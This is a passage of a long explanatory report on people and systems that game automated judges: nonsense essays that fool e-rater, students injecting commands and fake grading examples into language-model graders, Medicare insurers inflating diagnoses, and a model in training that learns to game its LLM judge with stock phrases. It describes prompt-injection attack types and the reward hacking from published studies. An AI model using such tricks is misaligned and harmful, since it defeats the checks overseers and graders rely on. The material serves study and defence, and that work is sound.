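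They then built a detector for BABEL essays. For comparison, they collected about 97,000 genuine student essays on the same questions, chosen to have e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays. They used 80% of all the essays to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The trees used the same features as e-rater's scoring formula. The detector correctly classified all of the remaining 41,260 essays.

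To measure false alarms, Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on another 434,656 essays from real tests. Their abstract gives 76 flags, but the detailed results add up to 90, or about one essay in 4,800. Nearly all of these were probably false alarms in the strict sense, because students are very unlikely to produce BABEL's prose. They still did little harm, because human readers had already judged 58 of the 90 essays impossible to score, given 31 the lowest score and given one a 2. In a high-stakes test, a flag also leads to another human reading rather than an accusation.

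### Why the next generator may get through

The detector's perfect result applies only to BABEL essays. Its test essays came from the same generator as its training essays, and BABEL has an unmistakable style. On e-rater's measure of vocabulary, the scores of BABEL essays and student essays did not overlap. An incoherent essay written in ordinary words would not stand out in this way. Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could use BABEL in a real test, and argues that it almost certainly can't catch students who use BABEL's tactics in their own writing. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, published a commentary that accuses ETS of trying to catch the people who exposed the software's failure instead of improving the software.

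Cahill and colleagues agree that they addressed only one strategy, and that an essay mixing some nonsense with sensible passages would be harder to catch. They also tested a more general measure, based on how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five writing tasks, it distinguished BABEL essays from students' essays fairly well. On the fifth, a summary comparing two sources, no threshold could make the share of BABEL essays caught exceed the share of honest essays flagged by more than 60 percentage points, so catching 80% of the BABEL essays would have meant flagging at least 20% of the honest ones.

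Language models have since made machine-written essays harder to detect. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) observes that only five years earlier even untrained readers could easily recognise one. A modern model writes coherent prose with normal vocabulary, so a detector that looks for BABEL's style or a lack of meaning would miss its essays. Such an essay may even deserve its score, in which case the operator has to establish who wrote it. ETS nevertheless received a patent on the BABEL detector in December 2023.

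### The second reader and ETS's reply

A human reader can catch exploits that no detector was built for. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS used e-rater on the GRE only to check a human reader's score. If the two scores did not match exactly after rounding, another person read the essay. Cahill and colleagues write that ETS normally discards the machine's score when the disagreement is large.

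Suppose a BABEL essay gets a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a human reader. Averaging the two would give the writer 3.5, but under ETS's rule a second person reads the essay and probably also gives it a 1, so the writer gains nothing. In the 2001 experiment, e-rater gave the same score as the human readers only about 34% of the time, so this rule would have sent roughly two-thirds of the attack essays to another reader.

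This arrangement also avoids a weakness of the AI Arbitrator, whose human reviewer receives a finished draft and may defer to it. On the GRE, the software checks the person's judgment instead of supplying a starting point for it. But a person must read every essay, so the software saves at most the second reading. The rule also fails when an exploit works on the human too. A well-memorised passage might earn the same undeserved score from both.

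ETS's main reply to its critics depends on this human check. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection states that ETS had changed or removed most of the mechanisms that fooled the early version, and that e-rater was not the sole judge of anyone's essay. It also argues that there is no basic evidence that people assess writing better, and that e-rater agrees closely with them. The first two points answer much of the BABEL experiment, which used a website without human readers. The last point is weaker, because agreement on honest essays is little evidence of how the software handles dishonest ones, as the drop from 93% to 65% showed.

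Outside testing became harder to arrange as the criticism grew. Perelman reports that ETS, which had given access to e-rater, later demanded the right to review any resulting publications and remove references to the organisation, while denying that this was censorship. Pearson, another testing company, refused access in 2012 because Perelman wanted to show why its software didn't work. A company may reasonably protect its software, but its critics are the people most motivated to find an exploit.

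### Students against language-model graders

Newer graders are often language models, so writers can also try to manipulate them with instructions hidden in an essay. Some old exploits still work. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) notes that repeated text inflated scores in systems built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

The best evidence of what students actually do comes from *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 2024 course on generative AI at National Taiwan University. GPT-4 graded the work of 1,028 students, who could run the grader about 80 times per two-week assignment and submit whichever result they preferred. In a survey, 47% admitted having tried to manipulate it. The course did not forbid this, and its subject attracted students who knew how to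 do it. The share was 51% among engineering and computer science students and 27% among liberal arts students.

One submission added its own grading criteria and scored 94 on a ten-point scale in each of 20 runs. A check on the range of scores would have rejected a 94, but not a 10. Students could also get a higher score without manipulation by rerunning the grader until it happened to give one, and one student compared this to a slot machine. The teachers could have prevented this by running the grader several times and using the average.

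Afterwards, the teachers had GPT-4 look for manipulation in one assignment, and it flagged about 44% of students, the same share who admitted to it. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove that GPT-4 flagged the right students, because false alarms and misses could have cancelled out. The teachers also used the attacks they had collected to rewrite the grader's instructions, but students reported that the last version was still very easy to manipulate.

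The possibility of human review may discourage some attempts to fool the software. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which studied a bioinformatics course, suggests that students may have refrained from manipulation because they knew teaching assistants could review their work. Nobody has tested this by comparing otherwise similar courses with and without human review.

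In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), adding one sentence that ordered an unprotected grader to give full marks raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Students can also game short-answer grading without giving the grader orders. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a system that scored genuine answers very accurately but accepted 43.5% of responses that listed as many plausible answers as possible. The researchers had not yet added such responses to its training data.

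*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that a student could reuse on any question. The study tested five language-model graders on 100 real answers to each of 30 questions. The attacks were handwritten commands, commands that another model refined using only the resulting scores, and a block of 32 invented grading examples in which every answer received full marks. On average, 56.9% of attempts raised the score. The handwritten and refined commands seldom worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the invented examples often did.

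Their test of two detectors shows the same problem as BABEL's successors:

| Attack | Recall of PIGuard | Recall of OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten commands | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Refined commands | 88.0% | 6.5% |
| Invented grading examples | 78.1% | 3.3% |

An operator who had tested only handwritten commands would have chosen OSS-Guard, which misses almost all other attacks. PIGuard's precision on those commands was 99.6%, but about half of the test submissions contained an attack. If only one in a hundred did, its precision would be about 70%. Assuming the operator can restore the correct score whenever PIGuard catches an attack, the invented examples still raised between 15% and 23% of scores, depending on the grader.

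### Templates and human raters in a current test

Pearson now combines automated detection with human scoring on PTE Academic, an English test. The main targets are templates, which are memorised responses with gaps for the topic. Pearson (2025) announced that from August 2025 human experts would work alongside AI to detect copied or unoriginal responses. A person now scores the content of every response to two of the speaking tasks, according to *the pte now has human raters*, an article on the English-test website TOEFL Resources. Previously, people saw only responses the software had marked as unusual.

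A second article from the site, *more on templates and human raters*, quotes Pearson's description of its detection system. The software gives responses to certain questions a score from 0 (no sign of gaming) to 1 (strong evidence of it), based on how similar they are to known templates, how much original content they contain and how coherent they are. Human raters see this information when they score the content. It can alert them to a template they don't recognise, but it could also prejudice them against an honest candidate who uses stock phrases. Pearson could measure any such bias with blind second readings, like those suggested above for the AI Arbitrator's drafts.

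Software alone still checks most of the written responses. Pearson updates its list of templates by searching websites and social media, so it can miss templates that never appear in public. TOEFL Resources reports that some students pay well-known tutors high fees for a template that nobody else will use.

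## Medicare payments: finding who inflates diagnoses

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. In 2025 about 35 million people, or 55% of those eligible, were in private plans under a scheme called Medicare Advantage, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The government pays the insurer a yearly sum for each member, calculated partly from the diagnoses the insurer reports. These payments will total about $615 billion in 2026.

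The formula is much simpler than a language model, but insurers can game it for similar reasons. It treats every case the same way, and the government publishes it, so an insurer can calculate what each extra diagnosis is worth. E-rater also added up weighted features, but it measured them in the essay itself. Here the insurer supplies those features, so it can game the formula by reporting illnesses its members don't have.

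### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives each member a risk score. The score depends on characteristics such as age and sex, and rises by a fixed weight for each category of illness. In simplified form,

payment = base rate × risk score.

CMS derives the weights from what similar patients cost in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Paying more for sicker members makes sense because insurers would otherwise lose money on them and try to avoid them.

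If the base rate is $12,000 and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to a member's score, reporting it for one more member brings in $2,400 a year. An insurer that reports it for an extra 5% of its 100,000 members receives another $12 million a year, even if it spends nothing on treating the illness.

Insurers look for diagnoses in ways that traditional Medicare does not. In a chart review, an insurer searches members' medical records for conditions that nobody reported. Healthcare Dive cites an analysis in which one in six members had a chart review in 2022 that raised their insurer's payment, and a MedPAC estimate that such reviews caused $24 billion in overpayments in 2023. Some insurers also send a health professional to members' homes. Both methods can find real illnesses that a doctor never recorded as a code, so it is hard to tell thorough reporting from upcoding, the illegal reporting of diagnoses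 that a patient's records do not support.

### Estimates of the cost

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on private plans in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14%. Most of this, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection. People who join private plans tend to need less care than their risk scores predict, so the insurer gains even if it reports every diagnosis correctly. Another $22 billion comes from coding intensity, the tendency for private plans to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same person. (Without these two effects, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare, which is why the parts add up to slightly more than the total.)

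Some of the $22 billion reflects fuller documentation rather than false reporting, because doctors in traditional Medicare often leave out diagnoses that don't affect their pay. MedPAC can't separate the two with the data it has, so the figure is not an estimate of fraud. CMS uses a figure of about $17 billion a year for diagnoses that the records may not support, according to *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, a memo by one of its directors (Ferraina, 2026). MedPAC's figure includes genuine, well-documented diagnoses that a traditional Medicare doctor would have omitted, but the CMS figure does not.

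Insurers dispute MedPAC's method. A memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for them, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at 1.5 to 2% (Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*). MedPAC's figure for 2026 is about 10% before CMS applies a standard reduction to the scores and about 4% afterwards. If the lower estimate is comparable with the 4%, the extra cost would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion instead of $22 billion. If it is comparable with the 10%, the standard reduction already more than cancels it. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* defends the commission. MedPAC's chair defended its work at an insurers' lobby event in September (Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

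The standard reduction lowers every private plan's risk scores by 5.9%, the minimum that the law requires. This is a crude repair because insurers differ so much. About 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity in 2024 was below the reduction, so the cut took more from those plans than their extra coding had gained them. Eight insurers had coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare. At exactly 20%, the insurer's scores are still about 13% too high after the cut:

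1.20 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.13.

CMS has also changed the formula. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a version called V28, designed to reduce the effect of coding differences on payments. MedPAC estimates that V28 lowered coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. The last two reductions should have lowered it by almost 6 points between 2024 and 2026, but it fell by only about 4, which suggests that diagnosis reporting kept growing in other ways. V28 is still one of the more successful repairs to a gamed adjudicator, and it didn't require accusing any insurer. But a formula that applies to every insurer can't identify which ones inflate diagnoses most. That takes audits or a way of comparing insurers.

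### The state of the audits in 2026

CMS checks diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. It selects some of an insurer's members, asks for the medical records behind their reported conditions, and has trained coders decide whether those records support the diagnoses. Ferraina acknowledges that the agency is several years behind. Its last significant recovery was of payments for 2007. Audits for 2011 to 2013 found that 5 to 8% of the payments were too high, but as of January 2026 CMS had not yet begun collecting that money.

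In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract and catch up on audits for 2018 to 2024. By late November 2026 it had started audits for all of those years except 2022 but had published no findings, according to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). CMS expected to begin issuing results for 2018 and 2019 by the end of the year.

How much these audits can recover depends on extrapolation, which means applying the error rate in the sample to the whole contract. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* (2025) gives the example of a $1 billion contract with a 5% error rate, for which CMS could recover $50 million. Without extrapolation, CMS recovers only the overpayments for the members it actually checked. Its largest samples contain 200 members. At the 2026 average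 of $16,242 per member, that would be

200 × $16,242 × 5% ≈ $162,000,

or about a three-hundredth of the extrapolated amount. An insurer that expects to repay so little has almost no financial reason to avoid inflating diagnoses.

In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule that allowed extrapolation, on procedural grounds (Crowell & Moring, *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs*, 2026). The government appealed, and in November 2026 CMS proposed essentially the same provisions again. CMS would extrapolate for payments from 2018 onwards and choose the sampling method itself (National Law Review, *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule*, 2026). It expects to collect about $9 billion for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). That is about half of the $17 billion it suspects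 it overpays each year. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Insurers have two serious objections. The first is that samples can be as small as 35 members. If one member in 20 had an unsupported diagnosis, a random sample of 35 would include none of them about 17% of the time, and other samples would greatly exaggerate the problem. The second is that CMS does not intend to apply the "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own data. CMS derived the payment weight for each diagnosis from that data, which may also contain unsupported diagnoses. If some of those patients did not have the illness, their lower costs reduced its weight, and an insurer paid at that weight only for confirmed cases may get too little.

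So far, more money has come from lawsuits and direct pressure. In January 2026 the insurer Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that it had billed for conditions patients didn't have. In May another insurer, Elevance Health, paid CMS $342 million after the agency threatened to stop its plans from enrolling new members (KFF Health News, *Medicare Advantage Company Pays $342M to Government in Midst of Billing Probe*). Together these payments are about 5% of one year's suspected overpayment. In September a federal inspector general found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to two plans, one run by Humana and the other by UnitedHealthcare (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

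### Why the highest reporter may not be the worst offender

A natural way to choose whom to audit is to start with the insurers that report the most illness. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, explain why this can single out the wrong ones. They model each insurer as choosing the reported rate d of some diagnosis that maximises

R(d) − λ c(d − d*).

Here d is the share of members for whom the insurer reports the diagnosis, and d* is the share who really have it. R(d) is the payment the insurer receives for reporting d. The function c gives the basic cost of exaggerating by d − d*, including the work of producing supporting evidence and the risk of penalties. This cost is zero for honest reporting and rises more and more steeply as the exaggeration grows. The number λ (lambda), which Chang and colleagues call the gaming deterrence parameter, scales the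 cost for each insurer. An insurer with a low λ is more willing to game, because it has fewer scruples or because exaggeration costs it less.

In their example, R(x) = x and c(x) = x². The insurer therefore maximises d − λ(d − d*)². It gains from raising d until the next small increase costs as much as it brings in:

1 − 2λ(d − d*) = 0, so d = d* + 1/(2λ).

The insurer reports the true rate plus an exaggeration that depends only on λ. Insurer 1 has λ = 10 and healthy members, of whom 5% have the illness. Insurer 2 has λ = 30 and sicker members, of whom 12% have it. The formula gives the rate each would report for its own members and for the other's:

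| | Insurer 1 (λ = 10) | Insurer 2 (λ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration, 1/(2λ) | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Reported rate for insurer 1's members (d* = 0.05) | **0.100** | 0.067 |
| Reported rate for insurer 2's members (d* = 0.12) | 0.170 | **0.137** |

An auditor sees only the figures in bold. Insurer 2 reports more illness than insurer 1 (13.7% against 10%), even though insurer 1 exaggerates three times as much. The auditor could tell which insurer exaggerates more only by comparing what both would report for the same members. For insurer 2's members, insurer 1 would have reported 17%, compared with insurer 2's 13.7%.

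An auditor can't work out λ from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown. A reported rate of 0.10 is consistent with a true rate of 0.09 and λ = 50, a true rate of 0.05 and λ = 10, or a true rate of zero and λ = 5. As the true rate approaches the reported one, λ goes to infinity, which describes a completely honest insurer. The report therefore only establishes a minimum, λ ≥ 1/(2d). Ranking insurers by this minimum would put insurer 1, at 5, above insurer 2, at about 3.7, which reverses the true order.

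### How a ranking remains possible

Chang and colleagues prove that if two insurers report on the same population, the one with the lower λ reports the higher rate. Each insurer raises its reported rate until the extra payment from reporting slightly more equals the extra cost. At the rate where the insurer with the higher λ stops, the other insurer's extra cost is still less than the extra payment, so it gains by reporting a higher rate. The proof assumes that the true rate is the same for both insurers but doesn't require knowing what it is.

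No auditor can hand one insurer's members to another, but it can compare similar members. Suppose that insurers A and B report diabetes as follows, in two age groups:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger members with reported diabetes | 8% | 6% |
| Older members with reported diabetes | 24% | 20% |
| Share of members who are older | 10% | 70% |
| All members with reported diabetes | 9.6% | 15.8% |

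B reports far more diabetes overall, but A reports more in each age group. With B's mix of ages, A would be expected to report

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 24% = 19.2%,

compared with B's actual 15.8%. If age were the only relevant difference between their members, A would be the more willing to game.

The method does the same with many characteristics at once. It treats the choice of insurer like a treatment in a medical trial and estimates its effect on the reported diagnosis. For insurers p and q, the effect is

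τ(p, q) = Eₓ[E(d | x, p) − E(d | x, q)].

In this formula, x stands for a member's recorded characteristics, and E(d | x, p) is the average rate at which insurer p reports the diagnosis for members with those characteristics. Eₓ averages the difference over the members in the comparison. A positive τ means that p has the lower λ. To estimate τ, the analyst trains a statistical model to predict reported diagnoses from x and the insurer's identity, then changes only the insurer's identity and measures how the predictions change. The analyst repeats this for every pair of insurers and sorts the insurers by the results.

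An estimation error can put two insurers in the wrong order only if it is at least as large as the true difference between them. The same applies when insurers slightly miscalculate what would pay best. The ranking is therefore more reliable for insurers that are far apart than for those that are nearly tied.

The result assumes that all insurers face the same payment formula and, apart from λ, the same basic cost function. Payments must rise with reported illness, but not at an increasing rate, or insurers might exaggerate without limit. Each kind of member must have some chance of being with each insurer, since an analyst can't compare how two insurers treat 90-year-olds if one has none. Most importantly, the recorded characteristics must capture every difference in health that affects both which insurer people join and whether they have the illness.

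MedPAC's results give a reason to doubt that last assumption. MedPAC attributes $57 billion to favourable selection, which means that people who join private plans differ from others in ways that risk scores miss. If people also choose between private insurers in ways that the scores miss, an insurer whose members are sicker than they look on paper will appear to exaggerate their diagnoses.

The characteristics must also be accurate, but many of them are diagnoses the insurer reported. An insurer that inflates heart disease as well as diabetes makes its members look sicker in the comparison, so its high diabetes rate seems normal. Basing the comparison on prescriptions or laboratory results, which are harder to fake, would reduce this problem.

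The ranking also doesn't show how much any insurer exaggerates. In the example, the two insurers differ by about 3.3 percentage points on the same members. They could be exaggerating by 5 and 1.7 points, or by 3.3 points and almost nothing. One insurer will rank first even when all of them are nearly honest, and if they all exaggerate equally, comparing them won't reveal it. Auditing random members from each insurer would measure the amount, because the coders determine how many diagnoses the records support.

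### Simulated insurers and real states

Real data rarely show who is gaming, so Chang and colleagues first tested the method on 20 simulated insurers, each with 500 members and a known value of λ. They varied how much members' health differed between insurers across 11 levels, from no difference to a large one, and created ten datasets at each level. In these simulations, the insurers most willing to game had the healthiest members, as in the example with insurers 1 and 2.

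The best causal method trained one model on all the insurers and weighted their members to make the insurers' populations more alike. Near the highest level of difference between those populations, auditing seven of the 20 insurers based on the method's ranking caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. The best outlier detector shown caught 52%, and choosing seven insurers at random would catch 35% on average.

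Outlier detectors flag unusual records, here by measuring each record's distance from its nearest neighbours. They miss gaming that is common or changes each record only slightly. ETS's detector could recognise BABEL's essays because no student writes like that, but an invented case of diabetes looks much like a real one. If most insurers exaggerate, the honest one may be the outlier. This could happen in Medicare, where eight of the ten largest private insurers had coding intensity at least 5 percentage points above the standard reduction.

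The weighted causal method's advantage disappeared when members' health did not differ between insurers. Averaged over audit counts from 1 to 20, it caught 61% of the five worst offenders and the outlier detector caught 65%, a gap too small to mean much. DragonNet, another causal method, caught more than either, at 76%. When members' health differed most, DragonNet fell to 70% and the weighted method rose to 84%. An operator can check how much the recorded populations differ before choosing a method, but the method that works best in a simulation may not work best in practice.

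When insurers' populations differed most, auditing those with the highest reported rates first caught 30% on the same average, compared with 47% for a random order. Chang and colleagues chose values of λ so that this approach would work when populations were similar and fail when they were very different. The simulations also satisfied all the method's assumptions, including the one that no relevant illness goes unrecorded. They therefore show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in Medicare.

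Data on private insurers' claims are hard to obtain, so Chang and colleagues used data from traditional Medicare for their real-world analysis. They took 37,893 people with a claim in 2018 and ranked the US states and the District of Columbia by how readily providers there diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, adjusting for age, sex, race and earlier diagnoses. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics on health care in each state, on the theory that for-profit providers have a stronger motive to game.

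Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, but all were weak. The highest was 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement), for the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that are for-profit. The next was 0.27, for the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals. Correlations this small leave most of the ranking unexplained. Only the first met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and with 104 statistics, chance alone would produce two or three positive correlations that strong on average.

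A state is also a poor stand-in for an insurer, since it contains thousands of providers who have different motives and don't decide together what to report. Chang and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and it provides little evidence either way about whether the method finds upcoding. The CMS audits could be a much better test. Once the agency publishes its findings for 2018 and 2019, researchers could use the method to rank the audited contracts without looking at the findings, then check whether the highest-ranked contracts had more unsupported diagnoses.

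### From a ranking to an accusation

An insurer can rank high for innocent reasons. If its doctors test more people for diabetes, they will find more of it, and the insurer's reports may be more accurate than its competitors'. The model counts the extra diagnoses as gaming because it attributes every difference between insurers with similar members to λ. Fining such an insurer would discourage the early diagnosis that Medicare should want. The model also counts previously unrecorded illness as gaming, which would most hurt insurers that accept people in worse health than their files suggest.

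Chang and colleagues also warn that accusations of gaming could be used as a weapon. A large insurer can hire lawyers and statisticians to contest a ranking, as Humana did to contest the extrapolation rule, but a small clinic or a patient is much less able to respond. Ranking individuals this way could harm them as false accusations harmed people in Michigan's unemployment system. Chang and colleagues add that individuals who game a system may do so because the system is unfair, not because they have bad character.

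They therefore propose "shadowing" studies, in which audits continue as before and officials can see the method's results but do not act on them. Officials can then compare the ranking with the audit findings to see how often it would have been right. This requires little beyond the analysis, but it works only if the audits also cover insurers or members that the ranking considers honest. Otherwise, officials can measure the ranking's precision but not its recall.

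CMS already uses predictive models to decide which members to check. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026), the models estimate whose risk scores would fall most after an audit, and CMS selects members for the 2020 audits from those who rank in the top quarter on at least one model. For 2018 and 2019, it used the top tenth. These models point to doubtful diagnoses within a contract, while the causal ranking compares how insurers behave with similar members. CMS could use the ranking to decide which contracts should get the largest samples and its own models to choose the records.

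Targeted selection finds more errors for the same work, but it makes the results harder to generalise. Suppose that 20% of the payments for the targeted quarter of members are unsupported, and 2% of those for everyone else. If payments per member are equal, the rate for the whole contract is

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%.

Applying the 20% to the whole contract would triple the bill. CMS can fairly extrapolate only to the group it sampled from, and its November proposal includes sampling from such subgroups. Also taking a small random sample of the remaining members would let the agency estimate how much its models miss.

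Ferraina also announced plans for an AI tool to help the coders read medical records. CMS will test the tool before using it, and human coders will still make every decision that could lead to a repayment. Insurers could try to game the tool, because they choose which records to submit, up to two for each condition under audit. Testers could prepare records that have a diagnosis in a prominent summary but no sign of the illness in the doctor's notes, then measure how often the coders accept the diagnosis with and without the tool.

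## A grader exploited by the model it was training

An AI model can come to game its grader without working out how, unlike an insurer gaming Medicare's formula, which has to work out which diagnoses pay. This is because the training process searches for answers that score well and makes them more common. It does so during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers, but developers often use an LLM judge when a correct answer can take many forms. The judge is then the adjudicator and the model in training is the party. If the model games the judge, the developer pays for training that makes the model worse.

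### How a trick spreads

Suppose that the model writes eight answers to a question. The judge compares each with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it, for a reward of 1 or 0. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the software then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts six of the eight answers, each of those has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. A trick therefore spreads fastest on hard questions, where it may be the only answer the judge accepts. Each success makes the model produce the trick more often, which brings more successes. The software has only the scores, so it can't distinguish a trick from a solution.

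### The run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run that failed because the model exploited its judge. They were training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. At four answers per question, the model had up to 120,000 graded attempts, far more than Maloyan's search for attacks used.

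During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, too few for most worked solutions. To find out why, the researchers gave the finished model 5,000 new questions and examined its answers. In 94% of cases, the whole answer was one stock phrase that normally introduces reasoning. Most of the rest were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct.

The researchers then tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They submitted ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock openings in four languages, as answers to questions from five test sets, three of them in mathematics. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a mistake. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them and how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance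 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
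| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

All of these models are now old, but comparing the columns is still useful. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run, matched human judgments almost as well as GPT-4o did. A developer who had checked it only on ordinary answers would have approved it.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

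Other simple defences were unreliable. Prompting the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled from 67% to 51%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Blocking the known phrases would not have been enough either. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones with a similar meaning, and one they found fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic questions.

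### The repaired judge

For the repair, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labelled answers that other researchers had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM and added 20,000 negative examples. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it wrong. They made sure none of the added sentences matched the ten test responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

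Multi-sub RM has the same base model but was trained without the added examples, so comparing the two judges shows what those examples contributed. Average false acceptance was 12.6% for the base model, 1.1% after training on the original examples and 0.1% with the added ones. Ordinary training as a judge achieved most of the reduction. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and agreement with people hardly changed. The repair also worked against punctuation marks, although the added examples were all sentences, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

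The researchers did not train a new model against the repaired judge. Their ten test responses are fixed, whereas a model in training would keep producing new ones and repeat any that the judge still accepted. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out this gap and summarise an experiment, *AdvJudge-Zero*, that partly fills it. In that experiment, a similar repair reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search then found strings that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The repair held for the length of the training runs, which used one pairing of model and judge, but a model trained for longer might have found the new strings.

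The tests also leave out answers that look like real work. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that learned to add a different problem to its answer. The judge graded the added problem and gave perfect scores, while the model's accuracy on the test questions was close to zero.

### Which weakness a model finds

A judge may have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model would exploit first. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced it before training by the rate at which the judge accepted it, and called the result exposure. For example, if a model writes 256 answers per training step, and 1% of them use a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the trick is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A trick that the judge accepts only 40% of the time, but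 that appears in 4% of answers, is rewarded about 4.1 times, so the model should exploit it first.

This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge. Predicting the trick that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only six. Models exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

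Lyu and colleagues also simulated a repair by having a rule reject one trick outright. In all four of these runs, the model exploited another trick, which the exposure calculation had correctly predicted in three of them. A developer who patches only the trick that has appeared should therefore expect the model to turn to the next one on the list.

An important limit of the experiment is that the small model almost never produced these tricks naturally, so the researchers first taught it to by planting examples in its earlier training. Without those examples, it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Exposure matters less for human parties, who can go straight to whichever trick the judge accepts most often.

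Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that a judge's error rate matters less than whether the model can trigger the errors. They cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because honest answers earned more reward. An imperfect repair may therefore be enough, as long as the trick earns less reward than honest work. That is harder to achieve on difficult questions, where honest work is seldom rewarded.

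### When the score rises and quality falls

The general warning sign is a judge's score that keeps rising while a trusted measure of quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the two diverge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to rate enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" model instead. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences and used these as imperfect judges.

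One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Nothing in the model changes, but as n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of what it usually writes. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as the gold model scored it, followed the curve

quality = d(α − βd).

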